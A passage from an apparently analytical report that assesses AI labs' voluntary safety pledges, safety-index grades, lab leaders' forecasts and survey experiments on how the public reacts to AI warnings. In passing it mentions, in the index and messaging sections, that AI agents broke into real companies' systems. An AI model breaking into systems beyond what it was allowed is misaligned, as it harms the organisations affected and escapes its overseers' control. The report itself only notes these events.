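| Red-team for every danger named in the pledge | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams enough resources or authority | 2 |
| Run an insider threat programme | 1, plus Palantir automatically |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies also advertise a model when they describe what it can do, and all 16 met the promise to join a forum by belonging to the same government consortium. Sharing information with the government was more demanding, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

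Cost only partly explains which pledges companies kept. A large company can easily afford to pay outsiders who find flaws, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to do so. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, partly because the standard was strict. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for public education about AI, but OpenAI got no point because the fund was meant to explain AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations and impact.

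It is even harder to tell whether companies keep vague pledges more often than precise ones, because the result for a vague pledge depends largely on how strictly the scorer reads it. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs' safety work. He said the wording was so loose that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the promise to empower trust and safety teams was just as vague, and only Google and Inflection got credit for it.

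Signing committed companies to little. The first seven companies limited their pledge to models more powerful than any then available, so it might never have applied to a company that stayed behind the leaders. The later version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Companies that later scored anywhere from 13 to 83 percent all signed, so outsiders could learn little from a signature about which companies were careful.

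### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues counted a pledge as kept only if the company had published evidence of keeping it. If the published evidence is accurate, a company's score is roughly

share of pledges kept × share of kept pledges that the company documents.

An audit that counts only publicly documented compliance can rank a less reliable company above a more reliable one. If one company keeps 80 percent of its pledges but documents only 60 percent of those, it scores 48 percent, while a company that keeps 55 percent and documents them all scores 55 percent. Secrecy can also be sensible, since describing how a company guards its weights may help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to get credit.

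Audits that rely on companies' own publications can also be too generous. Transformer reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues credited the company with including them, citing its 2023 announcement of the programme. Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. Wang and colleagues left out press reports and gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based mostly on what it had published about a later model, o1.

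Fortune's sources said that in the same period OpenAI was refusing its Superalignment team the computing power it had publicly promised. This was one of the company's best-known safety promises, but it was not one of the eight commitments. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research and the highest score in the audit, despite apparently breaking that promise.

Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. About a fifth of this gap is circular, because membership alone earned a company two of the 30 points, both for sharing information.

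The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, many of these companies promised what they were already doing or would soon have done, and a high score does not show that the pledge changed their behaviour. Comparing them with similar companies that never signed might help isolate the pledge's effect, but the audit covered only signatories. The scores also do not show companies' motives, since an insider threat programme protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public.

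### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists better risk management, more accountability and more transparency as the three intended outcomes.

*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not met every part of the pledge. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the signatories, also warns against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep. This is close to the idea of a promissory resource, but the group did not show that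 any company had profited in this way.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies. Twenty companies have now signed, so at least eight of them had not published a policy at the time of METR's count.

A company can also publish a framework that promises very little. Stelling (2025) scored the contents of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of its peers would score 51 percent, almost triple the median, so the median must be a little above 17 percent. This is fairly damning because each of these practices has already proved workable for at least one company. However, the scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company with a weak framework may follow it fully.

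### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, before that summer's break-ins and pauses, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

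Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades without publishing individual ones.

| Company | Overall grade | Change since December 2025 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
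|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | Down from D | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | D | F |
| xAI | F | Down from D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded before | D- | F |

The top three companies each got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling extremely capable AI. These grades suggest that the leading labs are better at disclosing their safety work than at preparing for the dangers they warn of. They could also mean that the reviewers doubt anyone has an adequate plan. The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

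The reviewers are qualified, and the institute says it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest, but some are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Two indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call without breaking any promise.

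Most of the index has little to do with promises, and the Seoul commitments are only one of its 37 indicators. Z.ai signed the commitments under its former name, Zhipu, and two years later still had not published a framework. xAI published one, but the reviewers found that nothing in it ties dangerous test results to release decisions. Yet Z.ai ranks above xAI overall, so the ranking is a poor guide to which companies kept the Seoul pledge.

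The index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and companies that did not. Seven of its nine companies were among the original 16 signatories, and five of those seven have published full frameworks. The other two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, were not original signatories, and neither has published a framework. Signing may have made a difference, but both are Chinese companies subject to different laws, and the five with full frameworks also faced approaching American or European legal deadlines.

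### Does public scoring change behaviour?

Companies have some reason to care about their grades, because journalists report them. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Fortune article, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades in the December edition. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, helped by a more detailed safety framework. xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, had not answered the survey. DeepSeek's grade had dropped to an F. All three had received the same kind of bad publicity, but only Meta improved. The approaching legal deadlines may explain its new framework better than embarrassment does.

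Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret, because a grade can fall when the standard changes. The July edition added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", despite its dispute with the Pentagon.

Scores may have more effect through campaigners than through the companies themselves. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's (2024) study of an older index of how technology companies treat users' rights. From internal documents and interviews with people from companies and civil society groups, Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. An AI index could help campaigners in the same way, even if no lab changes its conduct just to get a better grade.

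A company can also improve its score simply by publishing more. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page makes auditing easier, but it lets the company choose the evidence.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) opened its coverage of the July index with the weakening of safety commitments. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and criticized this as a "moving goalpost". Anthropic got a C+, the highest grade, in both editions of the index, even though it withdrew its pledge between them. The first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore the pledge, but its overall grade gave it little reason to do so.

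## Forecast scoring: were the predictions inflated?

It is hard to tell whether a promise about the distant future is hype, but lab leaders have also made forecasts with dates and numbers, and many of those dates have passed.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked how such forecasts had turned out over the previous 18 months. He scored AI experts, the public, heads of AI companies, himself, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public expected far too little progress. The experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the company heads were mostly too optimistic, and in Todd's view only slightly. Anyone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done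 well.

One of Todd's examples is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Revenue also exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027", a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected revenue of only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

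The experts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the equations of fluid flow. A year earlier, experts on a large forecasting panel had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell "far short" of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel was badly wrong on mathematics, though readers could reasonably have taken that gap as a sign that the labs were exaggerating.

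Todd's examples are less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Someone who wrongly expected it not to last would have underestimated mathematics, coding and revenue together. But superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9, 7 and 20 percent to the scores that language models later reached on three tests. Experts gave 21, 25 and 44 percent.

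Some people outside the labs foresaw the pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were slightly too high for a test of fixing software bugs and 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills. Many had assumed that labs would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny, and they seem to have overestimated that reluctance. Despite their high expectations for AI, they forecast only $16 billion in combined annual revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half of the actual $30.4 billion.

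Todd's verdict on the company leaders is a little generous. If something predicted within six months takes 18, it has taken three times as long as promised. That matters little to someone wondering what the 2030s will be like, but a lab that signed computing contracts based on the forecast still has to pay during the delay. His rule also covers only near-term forecasts, so we can't use it to judge whether a five-year forecast should slip by one year or by ten.

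Scoring compares a forecast only with what happened, so a lucky forecast can score as well as a well-founded one. Scores can distinguish the two only when there are many forecasts and they don't all depend on the same trend.

### What the lab leaders said

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
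| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed at most companies |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, same interview: within twelve months, AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Roughly true at Anthropic |
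| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2025, about one project: "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" | April 2026 | Hard for outsiders to check |

The forecasts' record would look better if the list included OpenAI's research intern, which arrived on schedule. WYSU's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's forecast alongside Amodei's. Zuckerberg's has a date and a number but is still nearly impossible to score. It is also hedged with both "probably" and "maybe".

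Amodei's forecast about code has received the closest scrutiny. A little over seven months after he made it, the AI safety research group Redwood Research examined it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The paper estimates that AI was then writing about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared software. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Amodei had told an interviewer that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant 90 percent of all its code, he replied "on many teams" and added that this was not uniform. Journalists mostly reported the first answer. Redwood objects less to the bold forecast than to the failure to admit that it was wrong, and advises against relying on Amodei's offhand figures when he has a reason to slant them.

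Redwood was charitable, because Amodei had not limited his forecast to Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged it against the whole industry and found it nowhere near true. A columnist at The Information asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, about the forecast, and it gave Amodei an F.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic, therefore, the change Amodei had expected within six months took up to ten, which is within Todd's range, and the change he had said might happen within twelve months happened on time. That same month, Amodei predicted that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering, a range that ends in January 2027.

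One miss should not change anyone's opinion of a forecaster very much. Redwood reads Amodei as having implied about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, which leaves 35 percent for the failure that occurred. A sceptic who had put the chance of failure at 80 percent would have given that outcome about 2.3 times as much probability as Amodei did (0.80 ÷ 0.35), which is a modest advantage. If the same thing happened on five unrelated forecasts, the advantage would multiply to about 60 to 1, and it would be hard to keep trusting Amodei's numbers.

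### From capability to use and benefit

Todd's finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too low applies to what models can do and what their developers earn. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent did by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, so earlier and later figures are not comparable. Under the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Over roughly the same months, the share of FrontierMath that AI could solve rose from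 40 percent to nearly all of it.

Larger companies use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average AI use rate of about 41 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. He also found that an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence", so the Bureau has used that term in its questions to businesses since October 19. The term now officially covers existing tools such as customer-service chatbots as well as the systems in the labs' most ambitious forecast.

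Companies can use AI without gaining from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, so Altman's forecast about company output counts as a miss. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. They too expect larger gains than they have seen, but much smaller ones than Amodei, who predicted 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

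Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the six-month forecasts of AI use that firms gave the Census Bureau with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent, but it grew by 14 percent, as TechInformed reports. At the end of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI by the following spring, and just over 21 percent were. If hype inflated ordinary firms' early forecasts, its effect seems to have faded quickly.

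The labs' revenue is evidence against concluding from these surveys that AI isn't useful. The mismatch may arise because the Census Bureau counts a shop that asks a chatbot one question every two weeks the same as a software company that spends millions on coding agents. A fairly small number of heavy users could account for much of the revenue.

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts of social benefit. Amodei's "compressed century" has a length but no starting date, because it begins only once sufficiently powerful AI exists. Altman's promises of abundance have no starting date or length.

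### AI as normal technology

The best sceptical argument no longer depends on doubting what the models can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than a separate, superintelligent species. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." He disagrees with the labs about what happens between an invention and its effects. He argues that people have to build products around it and organisations have to change how they work, and that better models speed this up only so much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated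 their case and warned readers not to adopt it merely because one new model had disappointed them.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had added an argument about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI improves very fast, and open-ended tasks. Their project had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This gap would explain why the forecasts Todd scored look so conservative, since many of them concern benchmarks with checkable answers. Todd had expected a similar gap in mathematics, between hard problems with known answers and new ideas, but it turned out smaller than he thought. AI's success in mathematics does not refute Kapoor and colleagues, because a proof can also be checked. OpenAI's research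 intern does not refute them either, because its tasks are well defined.

The slow spread of AI through business fits their theory well. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", similarly calls people's adoption of these tools normal and even boring. But Todd, who thinks AI is moving faster than almost anyone expected, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as usual for a while, so the adoption figures so far give little reason to prefer either view.

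Narayanan says that his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. This qualification is fair, but it exempts the event the labs are predicting, which makes his theory about as hard to score as the labs' forecasts. His claim that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work is easier to test. If systems like OpenAI's planned automated researcher arrive and the share of companies reporting higher profits stays near 37 percent, the sceptics will have been right on an important point.

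### Which forecasts get scored

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned online scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, reaches nearly the opposite verdict from Todd's. It had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as a hit, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

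Both scorers may be right. The Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are often loud because they are extreme, so it will contain many misses. Todd mostly looked at benchmarks and revenue, which have clear numbers and happened to be rising steeply. He also had a reputation to defend, because readers had accused him in 2025 of falling for chief executives' hype.

Critics' forecasts get even less scrutiny. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". None of the Ledger's settled forecasts is a sceptic's prediction that AI would fail.

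Deep hype survives because vague claims are left out of the scoring, whether the scorer is an admirer or a critic. Suppose an executive makes 20 predictions and puts dates on eight, of which four come true. An admirer can list four successes and a critic four failures, but neither list includes the other 12, which may have impressed investors the most. Scoring can make the problem worse by penalizing only specific predictions. Amodei got an F because he gave a number and a deadline, while a rival who said only that AI would transform programming would have got no grade. Redwood worries that its article will teach executives to stop making specific predictions, and it promises to praise those who keep making them.

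Forecasting panels avoid much of this by asking everyone the same questions in advance. Lab leaders mostly forecast in interviews and essays, where they can choose what to predict and how precisely.

### Forecasts that helped themselves come true

A forecast may score well partly because the forecaster helped make it come true. Amodei's own staff could affect whether his prediction about code came true. Redwood points out that people at an AI company may use its models as much as possible to learn how they work and to test the product, which raises the share of code that AI writes without making anyone much faster. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

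Money can have the same effect on a larger scale. Investors who believe that models will keep improving pay for the computing that improves them, so their optimism partly produced the scores that surprised the superforecasters. The superforecasters may have underestimated the spending as much as the technology. Expectations have also changed the labour market directly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures of 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Much of that construction is for demand that the labs and their suppliers expect but don't yet have.

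Belief and money did not make Musk's forecast come true, though, and they have not yet changed McKinsey's figure for profits. The labs' forecasts have been most accurate where the labs control the work and can pay for more of it, and less accurate where millions of other people have to change what they do. We would expect this pattern if the forecasts were performative, but also if lab leaders know more about their own models than about other people's businesses. A sharp fall in investment would help separate the two explanations, because if benchmark scores kept rising at the same rate afterwards, the money the forecasts attracted can't have mattered much.

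## Experiments and surveys: how audiences respond to AI warnings

A lab's forecast or warning can attract money only if the people who hear it react in ways that benefit the lab. Researchers can test this by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Such experiments can show whether people who hear that AI is dangerous conclude that it is powerful, and whether the lab benefits as a result, but not why the lab gave the warning.

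### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril and Sarah Shoker argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, and ran them between February and June 2024.

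Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third studies also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

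| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
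| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four hypotheses would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

Existential-risk headlines made people about a quarter of a point more inclined, on the five-point scale, to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Only the lower impact rating in the second study clearly fits the distraction argument, and it did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

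This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But Kayser-Bril's complaint was about politicians negotiating a law, who have limited time and must leave something out, whereas survey respondents can worry about everything at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

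### Does danger make AI look more able?

The same experiments partly test whether people who read that AI is dangerous infer that it is powerful. Readers did rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they had just read that claim in headlines. They were also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which mixes likelihood with capability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after their first study, so they later asked about likelihood and impact separately. The catastrophe ratings also don't show whether readers thought AI could do valuable work, which is what an investor needs to believe. Hoes and Gilardi did ask how powerful AI seemed in the second study, but they don't discuss the answers in the article.

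A smaller experiment asked about beliefs closer to what an investor would care about. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, participants answered questions that included six about AI replacing people, such as whether it would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

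Readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. Their combined answers to six questions about AI replacing people barely changed. Hou and colleagues calculated that these answers were about seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as if it had one. That is moderate evidence of no effect, and the questions mix what AI will be able to do with whether people would want it to. Still, the packet seems to have made readers more worried about AI without making them more impressed by it, which counts against the view that fear of AI helps sell it.

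The Doomsday part of the study had no control group, so answering questions twice could have caused some of the change. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading. The single question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, and the evidence that answers to it changed was overwhelming. The strength of that evidence is a poor guide to the size of the change, however.

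In the main part of their study, Hou and colleagues tested a claim much like Ramón López de Mántaras's, that describing models as if they were human makes them seem more advanced. Another 718 people read about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to what readers believed, apart from weak evidence of an effect on one question about AI teachers. This is some evidence against critics who blame the vocabulary, though a study done in a single sitting can't rule out an effect that builds up over years of reading such descriptions.

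People can change their minds more when they hear the whole argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, and their estimates were high to begin with. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. If that holds generally, warnings should have the least effect on people who have heard them for years, probably including most professional investors in AI.

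### Will people pay for safety?

Anthropic tells investors that losing its reputation for safety could hurt its business, which implies that some customers pay for caution. The closest test of this is a privacy experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), in which people could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who used the personalised AI bid more than theory predicted.

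People will pay for some kinds of AI safety, at least in an experiment. But the label was a perfect guarantee, which no lab can offer, and it protected the buyer. A customer who pays extra because a lab guards against biological weapons is mostly protecting strangers, and would be just as safe if somebody else paid. The privacy result is therefore weak evidence that customers choose Claude because of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe.

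Readers of the Doomsday packet lost confidence in safety testing. A lab that profits from looking careful needs people to believe that care makes a difference, so warning loudly could make its own safeguards less appealing.

Hopeful messages may benefit a lab more than warnings do. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. These readers became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI, and most companies would welcome both changes. The experiment was about energy and the climate, so it can't show that promises work better than warnings of extinction. But it is clearer evidence that statements about AI can shift public opinion in companies' favor than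 any of the experiments with warnings.

### Warnings and the demand for regulation

Frightening talk could also hurt labs. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggested in March that executives' doomsday comments might be honest and could backfire if they led voters to demand regulation. That might not be a setback for every lab, since Anthropic says it wants to be regulated.

The public seems to want regulation in any case. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The random variation shows how much each feature affects people's choices. Proposals that put safety first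 had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first. Government control had only about a 3-point advantage over company self-regulation, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

If the critics are right, labs should gain authority by presenting themselves as guardians against a danger. These results give little sign of that among the public, although a 3-point preference is too small to count as a rejection of self-regulation. Nobody in the study read a lab's warning, so it can't show whether one would have changed the result. People who thought AI was riskier cared more about safety, but they may have been more cautious to begin with.

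It is unclear whether trust in AI companies protects them from regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trusting technology firms and believing that AI needs regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions, according to a summary by the Sentience Institute. The results may differ because the American survey asked about slowing AI development and banning some systems, which is more drastic than regulating them. If so, a lab that earned trust by talking about safety might face weaker calls for a ban. But both results are correlations, and liking AI probably leads people both to trust its makers and to oppose bans.

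Campaigners who want stricter rules have tested warnings for their own use. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three on each, and respondents repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The method only compares messages with each other, so even the lowest-ranked could still persuade people. The test also took place before AI agents broke into real companies' systems, and those break-ins may have made the danger seem less abstract.

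More recent testing had a similar result. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policies, such as a "kill switch" and mandatory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Messages that relied on other people's warnings failed to make a plausible case for worrying about it. This suggests that a warning doesn't persuade people merely because an important person gives it. The support for the policies also suggests that demand for regulation doesn't depend on fear of extinction, in which case the labs' warnings aren't responsible for much of it.

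### What Americans thought in the autumn of 2026

Coxon's resignation that September put the danger of extinction in the news, and pollsters soon asked about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Most Democrats (76 percent) and most Republicans (54 percent) said too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that even the leaders of frontier labs were by then calling for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to Amodei's position.

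Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding two years earlier that people worry less about catastrophe than about more familiar dangers.

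These polls can't show whether the labs persuaded anyone, because the public had heard about real break-ins and layoffs as well as executives' warnings.

The polls are more informative about trust. If warnings made the public see labs as responsible, trust should have grown as the warnings did. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31 to 39 percent in a year, though it had been 40 percent in 2023. In Anthropic's own survey of 51,993 Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to manage what they build and 71 percent wanted regulation, according to a Chinese account of the results, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues cite a less negative result from five countries in 2025, where 33 percent believed that AI developers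 had the public's interests and safety in mind and 42 percent did not. There is no sign in these polls that warnings have made the labs popular, though trust might have been even lower if the labs had said nothing about danger.

### Investors, officials and job applicants

Public opinion matters much less to a lab than the opinions of a few thousand fund managers, legislators and researchers, and the two can differ sharply. YouGov (2026) found in February that most Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, but nine months later Anthropic's investors gave it $81 billion.

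A search found no experiments on how investors, officials or job applicants react to a lab's warnings or safety pledges, though some may exist. It also found none that varied a particular lab's safety claims and measured whether the public trusted that lab more. The most important step in the critics' argument, that warnings bring labs money, staff or authority, is therefore largely untested.

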